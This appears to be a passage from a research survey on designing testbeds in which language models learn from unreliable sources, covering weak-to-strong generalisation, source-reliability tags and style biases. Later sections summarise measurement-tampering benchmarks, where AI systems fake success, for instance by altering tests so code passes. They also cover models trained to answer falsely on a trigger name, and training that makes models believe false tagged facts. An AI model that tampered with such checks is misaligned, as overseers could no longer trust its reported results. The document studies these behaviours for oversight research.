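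Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on a weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. Students began learning the errors much sooner when the errors were on the longest questions. A researcher who stops training early may therefore conclude that a model ignores errors it would have learned later.

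In an extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's label. Students then closed only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. When the researchers added a confidence loss, a training term that encourages confident predictions, students closed 4.6% of the gap, with a margin of about 11 points, compared with about 80% originally. This experiment shows that a model will copy a label it can see, which is easier than working out the rule behind a supervisor's errors.

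The SciQ experiment is also limited because it used one dataset and linear students. A large network may be able to represent an error rule without learning it from the available data. In the main experiments, the strongest students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models supervised by people, because such models may be very good at predicting what people will say.

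### Later theory and experiments

Li and Cai (2026) give a mathematical version of the same idea in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They study students that learn by a linear method, and they measure error by squared loss. In the simplest case, a student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They describe two worlds in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the same spectrum (the sizes of the error's independent components). The student's error is 3 in the world where it cannot represent the larger component and 6, worse than the supervisors' average, in the world where it can.

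Li and Cai also simulated a collection of supervisors and compared each one's accuracy with how well its student performed. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they were structured, so accuracy was a much poorer guide to a supervisor's usefulness when its errors had structure. All of their experiments are synthetic, so they leave open whether this happens in practice. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks to see whether similarity between supervisor and student predicts the student's gain. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on how the two models complement each other as well as on accuracy.

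How closely the student fits its labels also matters. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − *c*√*D*,

where *D* measures how much the two models disagree and *c* is a constant. A student that reproduces its supervisor exactly has *D* = 0 and cannot improve on it, yet training on the supervisor's labels works to reduce *D*. Disagreement is not enough, though. Their matching upper bound also allows a student that disagrees to be worse than its supervisor.

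Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can outperform its supervisor in simple models. The student can correct for a supervisor that overfitted its own data, it can have a built-in preference for simpler solutions that suits the task better than the supervisor's, or it can combine easy features learned from the supervisor with harder ones from its own pretraining.

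The student's gain over its supervisor can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks and finds a case in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold would reduce the student's about a hundredfold. With more complicated targets or different stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

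Even random errors can occur in patterns. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced whole training sequences with random tokens. A model cannot predict those tokens, but after seeing a few it can predict that the next will be random too. The researchers suspected that models waste effort on such patterns by using earlier corrupted tokens to process later ones. They found that a short first stage of training, on sequences generated by random recurrent networks, led models to attend less to links between corrupted tokens as training went on. With this stage, a billion-parameter model reached the same final loss using up to 49% fewer tokens of ordinary text.

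### A procedure for choosing errors

A designer should compare at least two kinds of error, because using only one can determine the result in advance. When errors are random, as in the arithmetic worlds described earlier, the truth is the only pattern a model can learn. A model will instead learn a single false rule if that rule produces 70% of the labels and nothing identifies the reliable ones. Neither experiment would show how the model treats a different kind of error. Burns and colleagues note of their own experiments that it is trivial to choose errors that student models overcome, such as random noise, but that these are unlike the human errors they want to study.

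The designer should first fix the error rate, measured as the share of labels that are actually wrong. She should then calculate how much more often the correct answer appears than the most common wrong answer, both overall and within each group of questions that the model can distinguish. If this lead disappears in one condition, the model may fail there because the correct answer is no longer the most frequent, and the comparison will not isolate the effect of predictability.

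In the town, she could keep B wrong in 40% of its statements and vary the share of those errors that follow a false rule, from none to all. As long as the wrong statements are chosen at random, the true answer would always be more common than the false one, which would make up at most 40% of B's statements. In a separate comparison, she could keep the false rule and vary whether B applies it at random or only on certain streets. If she changed both settings at once, she couldn't tell which had affected the model.

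A researcher who wants to vary the error rate has to decide whether to replace correct labels or add wrong ones. Replacing them reduces the number of correct examples, while adding wrong ones makes the dataset larger. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples did more harm than adding wrong ones, so results from the two methods are not directly comparable.

True and false statements should have the same length, format and wording unless the experiment is about those features. If a false arithmetic rule leaves out a step, the wrong solutions will be shorter, and a model may favour them for that reason. The placement of errors needs the same care, because a model can learn where errors occur if they are all in one block of documents.

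Before the main experiment, the designer should check that the model can learn the false rule. She can train a copy of the model on labels that always follow the rule and test it on new questions. If the copy fails, errors that look coherent to her may be no easier for the model to predict than random ones. At several points during training in the main experiment, she should score the model separately on new questions that the source gets wrong. Accuracy on these questions shows whether the model has learned the truth, and agreement with the source shows whether it has learned the error.

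## Marking which sources deserve trust

In the invented town, source A is right more often than source B, but a model can use this difference only if it can tell their statements apart. The designer therefore has to decide how clearly to mark each statement's source. She can add an explicit tag, such as the source's name, or give each source its own writing style, so that A reads like a newspaper and B like a forum post. She can also leave the statements unmarked and test whether the model still learns which ones are true, as models trained from scratch sometimes do when the errors follow no rule.

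### Measuring signal separation

A natural measure of signal separation is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing a statement's mark reduces uncertainty about whether the statement is correct:

I(*M*; *C*) = H(*C*) − H(*C* | *M*).

*M* is the mark, and *C* indicates whether the statement is correct. H(*C*) is the uncertainty about *C* before seeing the mark, and H(*C* | *M*) is the average uncertainty after seeing it. For an event with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is H₂(*p*), introduced with the four-token world.

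Half the statements about the town come from A, which is right 90% of the time, and half from B, which is right 60% of the time. Overall, 75% are correct, so a reader who cannot see the tags has H₂(0.75) = 0.811 bits of uncertainty about whether each statement is correct. With the tags, the uncertainty is H₂(0.9) = 0.469 bits for A's statements and H₂(0.6) = 0.971 bits for B's, an average of 0.720. The tags therefore reduce uncertainty by about 0.09 bits per statement.

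If A were always right and B were right half the time, 75% of the statements would still be correct. But the uncertainty would be zero for A's statements and one bit for B's, so the tags would be worth 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, more than three times as much. The designer can thus change signal separation without changing the error rate, as these calculated values show:

| Reliability of A and B | Mark | Statements correct | Signal separation |
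|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | None | 75% | 0 bits |
| 75% and 75% | Source tag | 75% | 0 bits |
| 90% and 60% | Formal style, in 80% of A's statements and 20% of B's | 75% | 0.03 bits |
| 90% and 60% | Source tag | 75% | 0.09 bits |
| 100% and 50% | Source tag | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| 90% and 60% | A label on every correct statement | 75% | 0.81 bits |

Mutual information also depends on how often each source appears. If the designer copies each of B's statements into three documents, the value of the tags drops to about 0.06 bits, although neither source's reliability has changed. The measure assumes an ideal reader. A name at the start of a sentence and a slight difference in punctuation could carry the same number of bits, but a small model might learn to use the name and miss the punctuation.

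### What a tag is worth when sources disagree

Suppose A calls someone a baker and B calls the same person a potter. If the ten occupations are equally common and the sources make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule weighs each occupation by the probability that the sources would say these things if it were the true one:

- Baker: 0.9 × (0.4/9) = 0.0400
- Potter: (0.1/9) × 0.6 = 0.0067
- One of the other eight: 8 × (0.1/9) × (0.4/9) = 0.0040

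Dividing each figure by the sum of all three gives a probability of 79% for baker, 13% for potter and 8% for something else. If the tags are hidden, A is equally likely to have said either word, so baker and potter each get the average of 79% and 13%, which is 46%. A and B disagree about roughly 456 people, so even an ideal reader would give about 150 fewer correct answers with the tags hidden.

This reader already knows how reliable A and B are, which no model could learn from the town's original 2,000 statements.

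A third source can help show whether A or B is more reliable. If source C is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, it will agree with A on about 72% of the people and with B on about 49%, which suggests that A is better. As *REALM* (2026) recounts, in 1979 Dawid and Skene introduced a method that estimates each annotator's error rate without any correct labels. *REALM* estimates reliability while it fine-tunes a language model, which worked better than merging the annotators' labels first. But agreement is only evidence of reliability if the sources are independent. If C copied its statements from B, the two would always agree and B would look better than A. Confirmed answers avoid this problem, and the main experiment on how models learn to trust a tag uses them as evidence.

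### Random tags and implicit meta-learning

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests whether a model that has learned which of two sources is reliable then learns more from that source's new statements. Each source is a random string of six characters, so pretraining gives the model no reason to favor either one.

The dataset covers 4,000 famous people. The researchers replaced their names with random aliases and wrote six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. A definition links an alias to a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" is a statement by the source "qwerty" that xyz is Cleopatra. Definitions and questions are separate training examples, so the model has to combine information from different documents. The researchers replaced most exact dates with decades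 or centuries, because a precise birth date could identify a person without a definition.

Training has two stages, with different people in each:

| Stage | Share of people | Definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | Reliable tag, correct name | Yes, using the alias |
| One | 25% | Unreliable tag, wrong name | Yes, using the alias |
| One | 10% | None | Yes, using the alias |
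| One | 10% | None | Yes, using the real name |
| Two | 8% | Reliable tag, correct name | No |
| Two | 8% | Unreliable tag, correct name | No |
| Two | 8% | New tag, correct name | No |
| Two | 6% | None | No |

In stage one, the model can learn which tag to trust by comparing the definitions with the answers. If an unreliable definition says that abc is Socrates, the answers about abc describe someone else. In stage two, the model sees only definitions, and all of them are correct. If it later answers questions better about people whose definitions had one tag than about people whose definitions had another, the tag must be the reason.

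The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, for 20 passes through the stage-one data and 10 through the stage-two data. They repeated the experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases, tags and groups.

In stage one, the model trained on five questions about each person and was tested on the sixth. Compared with no definition, correct definitions improved its answers and wrong ones made them slightly worse. The model therefore absorbed some false definitions even though they contradicted the answers in its training data.

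After stage two, the model answered questions better about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. The training loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had learned to reproduce both kinds about equally well, but it used the reliably tagged definitions more when answering questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and researchers usually produce it with an algorithm designed for it. Here, ordinary training in stage one changed what the model learned from new statements in stage two. Stage two had no questions that this preference could help answer, so nothing in that stage rewarded it.

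### A new tag beat the reliable one

The researchers also asked the model for the name behind an alias, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger on this test, although the model was less accurate overall. However, the model was more accurate on definitions with the new tag, which it had never seen in stage one, than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they trained a model on both stages' data together, it was more accurate on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

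This result makes it harder to say what the model learned about the reliable tag. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag, which would produce the same gap between the two. With only those two tags, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt that the model had learned to trust the reliable source more. Designers should therefore include a third tag with no history, so they can tell whether the model gained trust in one source or lost trust in the other.

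### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

In the main experiment, the reliable tag is always right and the unreliable tag always wrong. The researchers weakened this link by making the reliable tag right for a fraction α of people and the unreliable tag wrong for the same fraction. If the two tags are equally common, signal separation is 1 − H₂(α), which is 1 bit when α is 1, 0.71 bits when α is 0.95, and zero when α is 0.5.

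At α = 0.5, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they fitted the answers in its training data. As α rose, the gap in absorption between the tags grew. At 0.95, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though its training data included answers that contradicted those wrong definitions.

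The effect also depended on word order, which was normally tag, alias, name. On the direct naming test, the effect appeared only when the name came last. When the alias came after the name, the model performed very poorly, much as the models trained on invented biographies could rarely name a person from a birth date. When the alias came first and the tag last, the effect was absent on the naming test and weaker on the ordinary questions.

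The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, which may be because they had already learned more facts. A model can detect that an answer doesn't fit Socrates only if it has learned something about Socrates. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. The evidence from T5-3B, which has a different architecture, is less convincing. The paper counts it as a replication, but its appendix describes the results as unclear in some versions and reports no effect in at least one.

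To remove the need for prior knowledge, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether that number was in a list of eight. The effect was weak but statistically reliable over 50 runs. When they added more than 12 questions per alias, the model could answer new questions with up to 99% accuracy, and the definitions stopped making a difference. If a model can work out the answers without its sources, an experiment may not detect trust in any of them, so the designer has to limit the other evidence. The effect also appeared in a version with images of handwritten digits and a convolutional network, a type of model common in image recognition.

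### Possible mechanisms

A possible explanation is that stage one made the gradients for a definition and for a question about the same person more similar in direction for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. The gradient for a training example determines how training adjusts every weight to reduce the loss on that example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer.

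The researchers tested this after stage one, using stage-two people the model had not yet trained on. The cosine similarity between the gradients of definitions and questions, which measures how closely their directions match, was higher for the reliable tag. The squared distance between the gradients was not smaller for the reliable tag and may even have been smaller for the unreliable one, probably because the reliable tag's gradients were larger.

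Experiments that varied batch size, the number of examples that contribute to each weight update, also provide some evidence. Earlier theory suggests that small batches favour regions where gradients agree. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost disappeared when each update used nearly the whole dataset. But larger batches also made the model less accurate on every group, so the weaker effect may only reflect poorer learning.

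Another explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions from the two tags differently and learns to look up only the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes to recover, from the model's activations on a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The probes failed when the order was tag, alias, name and succeeded when it was alias, tag, name, but the model preferred the reliable tag with both orders. It therefore doesn't seem to need an easily readable record of the tag when it answers. It might still retrieve facts only from where it stored the reliable definitions, or hold the tag in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

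The model might also have learned that the tags mean something like "is" and "is not". To test this, the researchers trained a model only on stage-two definitions, with those words in place of the random tags. The model did better with "is" definitions on the naming test but not on questions about attributes such as country, so this interpretation explains only part of the result. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests a broader interpretation, in which the model infers which source is reliable because that hypothesis best explains the rest of its training data.

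### Later work on tags

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to accept statements placed inside a tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents that each followed a tagged fact and were written as if that fact were true. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model about it. They counted the fact as believed only if the model acted on it without citing the tag or prompt. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

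Most of the tagged facts in training were false, but the documents that followed always agreed with them. Trusting the tag therefore helped the model predict its training data, as trusting the reliable tag did in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. In both experiments, the model learned to trust what helped it predict, which need not be true. Sutradhar and Roger also included documents about true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The resulting trust was shallower than the belief a model acquires from training on a single false fact, and the model abandoned its answer more easily when a user challenged it.

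Researchers have also added tags to ordinary pretraining text, mainly to make learning faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the tags helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, but quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) got a similar gain from more detailed quality scores. These results suggest that a coarse label such as "high quality" may be less useful to a model than a specific one, but they don't show that the models trusted better sources more.

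Tags can also make models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this effect in models trained on artificial grammars. A designer who trains with tags and tests without them may therefore underestimate what the same model could have learned from the text alone.

The order of training can also mark a source. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned models in six stages on facts about random aliases and found that the models' activations revealed the stage in which they had learned about each alias. If a model is trained on all of one source's statements before another's, it may be able to tell the sources apart by when it learned their statements, even if the designer has removed the source tags.

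### Writing style as a mark

Pretrained models already have preferences about style before an experiment begins. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured these preferences by training models on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. The researchers wrote each set in a different style, using five differently worded biographies per set. All the facts were invented, so neither style was more accurate and signal separation was zero.

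After fine-tuning, LLaMA2-7B assigned probabilities to short statements of the two versions. The preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which the version from the first style got the higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

| Comparison | Average score | Range across the five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 55.0% to 80.1% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 53.4% to 75.5% |
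| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 52.5% to 77.6% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | 48.1% to 74.5% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 54.3% to 76.0% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% to 55.5% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 45.8% to 54.7% |

The model favoured formal text, but birth dates strongly influenced most of the averages. Without them, the preference for scientific reports over social media would fall from 59% to 55%. The researchers also repeated the style comparisons with test statements written like a novel, in case the model simply preferred text that resembled the question. The model still preferred newspapers to novels by a similar average margin, but the score for birth dates fell from 80% to 57%, while that for majors rose from 64% to 84%. The average is therefore more dependable than the result for any one kind of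 fact.

The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in Pythia-6.9B and two Chinese models, with scores between 57% and 77%, and was stronger in larger Pythia models. If a designer gives source A a formal style and source B an informal one, the model may therefore favour A before it has seen any evidence that A is reliable.

Li and colleagues suggest that models prefer features that were associated with agreement in their earlier data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and began each group's biographies with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, additional biographies in a neutral style supported one group's version more often than the other's. For the remaining people, each group had only one biography, so the model could not prefer a version because it had seen it more often.

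The preference score was close to 50% when both groups had equal support. When one group had nine supporting biographies for every one that supported the other, the model also favoured that group's statements about the remaining people. The same happened when the only mark was whether an invented journal's volume number was below or above 1,000, so the model could learn a mark that depended on comparing numbers.

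The researchers then used this method to change the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. Equal support for the two removed the preference, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it. This is good evidence that agreement can create a preference during fine-tuning, but without a controlled experiment on pretraining, it remains uncertain whether the original preferences arose in the same way. Agreement also doesn't show that a statement is true. If most sources in a testbed repeat the same mistake, a model that learns preferences this way may learn to distrust the sources that are right.

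### When a model learns the mark instead of the truth

A model that relies only on a mark can do very well in an experiment without learning how to judge a claim. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) shows how this happened in a widely used collection of real and fake news. The collection has 21,417 real articles, all from one news agency, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore separate real from fake by recognising the publisher.

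One field in the data lists each article's subject, and the real and fake articles share no subject labels. A classifier given only this field got a perfect F1 score. Since the two classes are almost equally common, this mark carries nearly one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-no question. The word "Reuters" was almost as informative, appearing in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones.

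When Verma discarded the subject field, deleted the agency's name and removed duplicate articles, a simple word-based classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. It still scored 0.926 after he also deleted the 1,000 words it relied on most. There were too many differences between the real and fake articles to remove one at a time. For example, the real articles used news-agency conventions such as naming the weekday, while the fake ones had phrases common on websites, such as "featured image".

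Verma then trained classifiers on articles about some subjects and tested them on articles about others. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 for his best word-based classifier. DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, had done slightly better on the original test but fell further, from almost 1 to 0.871. Its F1 score was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects and 0.26 on articles on the new subjects. Much of the F1 drop came from a badly placed classification threshold, because fake articles were much rarer in the new test. The threshold doesn't affect average precision, but the rarity of fake articles may explain part of that drop too.

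All the models did little better than guessing on LIAR, a separate set of political statements rated by fact-checkers. Their AUROC scores were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". The change in length and format may explain some of the failure, since LIAR's statements average 18 words while the news articles average about 415. The results on new subjects don't have this problem, but changing the subject also changed several other features of the articles.

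A larger model or more articles of the same kind would not solve the problem. No publisher in the collection has both real and fake articles, so recognising publishers would give the same answers on the training data as recognising false claims, and it is much easier.

Responding to a source and judging its reliability are also different abilities in current language models. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models prefer sources with better reputations, but *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%.

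### Varying truth within each source

The remedy is to give every source both true and false statements. Verma suggests collecting retracted or corrected articles from a single outlet, or pairing true and false articles by outlet and topic. In a testbed, the designer can set each source's reliability between 0% and 100%.

This limits how informative she can make the tags. With reliabilities of 90% and 60%, A makes 100 false statements about the town and B makes 600 true ones, so she can test whether the model ever rejects a statement from A or accepts one from B. With reliabilities of 100% and 50%, the tags carry more than three times as much information, but A makes no false statements, so she can't distinguish a model that believes A because of its tag from one that checks what A says.

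False statements from A are a useful test only if the model has another way to detect them. In the town, when only A and B have described a person, a model can do no better than follow the more reliable source. The designer could add confirmed occupations or a third source, or use arithmetic instead of the town. She can then score the model separately on true and false statements from each source. A model that relies only on the tag will accept A's true and false statements equally often.

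The researcher should also present the same statement with A's tag, B's tag, a new tag and no tag, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer. Because the statement doesn't change, any difference must come from the tag. Unless style is the mark under study, the two sources should also match in subject and wording, because the model could otherwise still identify them after she removes their names.

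Testing on new sources also helps, because a model cannot pass by memorising source names. *TRACE* (2025), which trains a model to score the reliability of web articles, puts 80% of its sources in the training set and keeps the others for validation and testing. But if reliable sources share a formal style, a model that has learned only to prefer formal writing will also do well on sources it has never seen. The designer can check for this by rewriting some of the reliable sources' test statements informally and some of the unreliable sources' formally, without changing their claims.

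## Setting the difficulty and dividing trusted from untrusted data

The designer also has to decide how hard the questions should be and which ones will have labels known to be right. These decisions are connected because people can usually check answers to easy questions but often can't check answers to hard ones. A testbed can imitate this by giving the model trusted labels on easy questions and testing it on hard ones. But "hard" can mean several things, and splitting the data by difficulty may also split it in ways the designer did not intend.

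### What makes a question hard

A question can be hard for the model, as multiplying two eight-digit numbers is for a small transformer, even though anyone with a calculator can label the answer correctly. A question can also be hard for the labeller, as when hurried raters misread a sarcastic film review that a language model classifies easily. The model may also respond to some other feature of the data instead of the truth. For example, when it has to judge whether a politician's statement is accurate, it may respond to whether the statement is left-wing.

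The designer can measure difficulty for the model by training a copy on correct labels and testing it on new questions. Difficulty for the labeller is the source's error rate on those questions. Competition from other signals is harder to measure, because the designer has to guess which signals the model might use and then test the model on questions where those signals predict the wrong answer.

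One change to the questions can affect all of these at once. Suppose everyone in the invented town rents from a landlord who also lives there, and each source reports landlords as reliably as occupations. The designer can then ask what someone's landlord does for a living. If a source has to get both steps right, A is right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and B 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. A source that names the wrong landlord will still give the right occupation about one time in ten, which would raise the figures to about 82% and 40%.

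The model now has to combine two facts, and the share of correct statements (ignoring lucky hits) has fallen from 75% to 58.5%. The source tags have also become more informative, because A's lead over B has grown from 30 percentage points to 45. If the model does worse on these questions, the designer can't tell how much is due to the extra step and how much to the extra errors, and the better tags may hide part of the decline. She can separate the effects by changing one thing at a time, as in these calculated examples:

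| Version of the town | Steps | A and B correct | Value of the tags | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | One | 90% and 60% | 0.09 bits | Nothing |
| Landlord questions, answered from the sources' own reports | Two | 81% and 36% | 0.16 bits | The question and the labelling |
| Landlord questions, with error rates reset by the generator | Two | 90% and 60% | 0.09 bits | The question |
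| Original questions, with less reliable sources | One | 76% and 41% | 0.09 bits | The labelling |
| Original questions, with B's errors following a rule | One | 90% and 60% | 0.09 bits | Telling the truth from a rival answer |

Reliabilities of 76% and 41% produce the same share of correct statements as 81% and 36%, but the tags are then only as informative as they were in the original town. In the last version, whenever B is wrong, it could name the next occupation on a fixed list, which is a rule the model could learn.

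### Easy trusted data, hard untrusted data

The simplest trusted set would be a random sample of all the questions, with correct answers attached. The model could then learn from correct answers to hard questions, but someone would have to know those answers. Researchers who study how to supervise very capable models want to know what happens when nobody does, so they restrict the trusted set to questions that people can check.

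Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets on this plan. Measurement tampering means interfering with the measurements that people use to judge whether a task has succeeded. For example, a coding model might alter the tests of its program so that they pass. Each example in the datasets has several yes-no measurements and one correct answer:

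| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault after a short program runs? | The highest shine and hardness in the vault, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" | Programs built from 29 templates that can't fool the measurements |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story really make its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | Simply written stories from a narrower set of prompts |
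| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition in a list? | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | Texts with no edits that imitate the effects of meeting the condition |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Whether it passes each of its tests | Functions of four lines or fewer |

The measurements always match the correct answer in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they can all be positive when the correct answer is no, a case the researchers call a fake positive. In one program, the protector's code replaces the functions that report the vault's shine and contents. The robber's code then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three measurements are positive.

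The designers can inspect the vault, so they can be certain of the truth about the diamond. For the stories, both the measurements and the "correct" answer are GPT-4's predictions of what would happen next. A detector's score on the stories therefore measures agreement with GPT-4.

The trusted sets also required some knowledge that their users would not have. A four-line function can pass its tests and still be wrong, so Roger and colleagues deleted the short functions that were incorrect but passed at least some tests. They could do this because they already knew which functions were correct, but a company with real code would know only how long each function was.

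### What the model sees, and how the detectors score

During training, the model receives the text and measurements of every example but no correct answers for the untrusted ones. The researchers used these hidden answers to score the detectors, to choose which methods to present in the main part of the paper, and to set two ceilings on how well a detector could do if it had them. Fine-tuning the whole model on the correct answers sets a generous ceiling, because the model may learn something new. Training a linear probe on them sets a stricter one, because the probe can only use what the model already represents in a simple form.

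The main score is the AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. It excludes examples with a negative measurement, because pressure to look successful wouldn't push an AI system to produce them.

The most successful method uses the fact that tampering sometimes fails. If code hides the loss of the diamond from only one measurement, the measurements will disagree. Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe on its activations to distinguish trusted examples from those whose measurements disagreed, hoping it would also detect successful tampering. On the diamond dataset, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93. A probe trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives look stranger than real ones, reached 0.91. A third method, which fine-tunes the model's overall verdict without the untrusted positives,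 reached 0.89.

The paper is inconsistent about how close these scores are to the ceiling. Its results section states that no method comes close on the diamonds or the stories, but a summary table lists four methods that come close on the diamonds, and the discussion describes the results on both datasets as almost matching the ceiling. The scores also come from a somewhat simplified test set. The researchers left out programs in which the diamond stays in the vault but at least one measurement would have been positive without it, because they reasoned that a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would both be useful. These programs made up half of the generated data.

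On the text properties, looking for evidence of tampering beat the simple baselines but stayed below the ceiling. On function correctness, no method improved much on the baselines. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the task being hard for the model, which predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with over 0.9 on the diamonds. They also note that a failed test often means only that the program has a bug, so failed tampering leaves no distinctive evidence. The result therefore doesn't show whether the methods would work on code that the model understood well.

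### Easier questions with a stronger rival

Variations on the stories show why the designer has to distinguish between kinds of difficulty. In an easier version, the AI's honest ways of making money rarely sounded like tampering, and nobody else interfered with the audit. As far as the researchers could measure, the two best methods solved this version, though they had done less well on the original stories.

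In another version, each story came with a note stating whether the measurements would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering. This made the measurements easier to predict, but the best method stopped working. Its probe could learn to recognise stories in which the auditor would notice something wrong, and the auditor doesn't notice successful tampering. Some versions of the method that trained the whole model from the start, instead of adding a probe to a model that already predicted measurements, reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers suggest that learning to predict the measurements had made the model focus on the auditor's findings.

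Probes can also learn the wrong thing from a trusted set without any such note. On the original stories, probes trained only to predict the measurements on trusted examples had AUROCs well below 0.5, meaning that what they learned from simple, honest stories tended to rank complicated ones in the wrong order.

Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into fixed datasets, so no model was trying to avoid detection. They consider this a major limitation and propose, as a next step, training models that have an incentive to tamper.

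### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models that give false answers themselves, whereas in the datasets above the falsehoods are in the measurements. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 yes-no datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training target is the correct label when the name "Alice" appears in a question and follows a false rule when "Bob" appears.

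Bob's errors are coherent. For addition, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Shown "26 + 38 = 74", a model that has learned the rule answers "True" for Bob and "False" for Alice. For geography, Bob believes that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. To judge whether one sentence contradicts another, he looks for words such as "not" and "never".

Each dataset has its own measure of difficulty. An addition problem is harder when the smaller of its two numbers is larger, a question about a city when the city has fewer people, and a question about a book's author when the book has fewer ratings on Goodreads. For three language datasets, including the science questions in SciQ, difficulty is the average loss of the Pythia models. The easiest quarter of each dataset counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

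Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct label from the model's activations on Alice's questions, then applied them to Bob's. They reported the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels for Bob's questions, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions. Both probes read the model's last layer. When probes were trained and tested on questions of all difficulties, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When they were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested only on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. A probe could therefore still read the truth from these models even when they gave false answers to questions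 harder than any it had trained on.

The recovered share is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together. A share of 1 means full recovery, but on the authors dataset, where the models barely learned Bob's rule, the share ranged from about −19 to 5 depending on the method, because the floor and ceiling were both 0.64. The researchers therefore averaged the AUROCs across datasets before calculating the overall share. They also left out the dataset on city populations, because its easy quarter contained only "true" answers.

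Some methods need no labels, so they can train on the hard questions too, but two such methods did worse with those questions included. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on everything. A related method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction along which statements and their negations differ most, fell from 54% to 36%.

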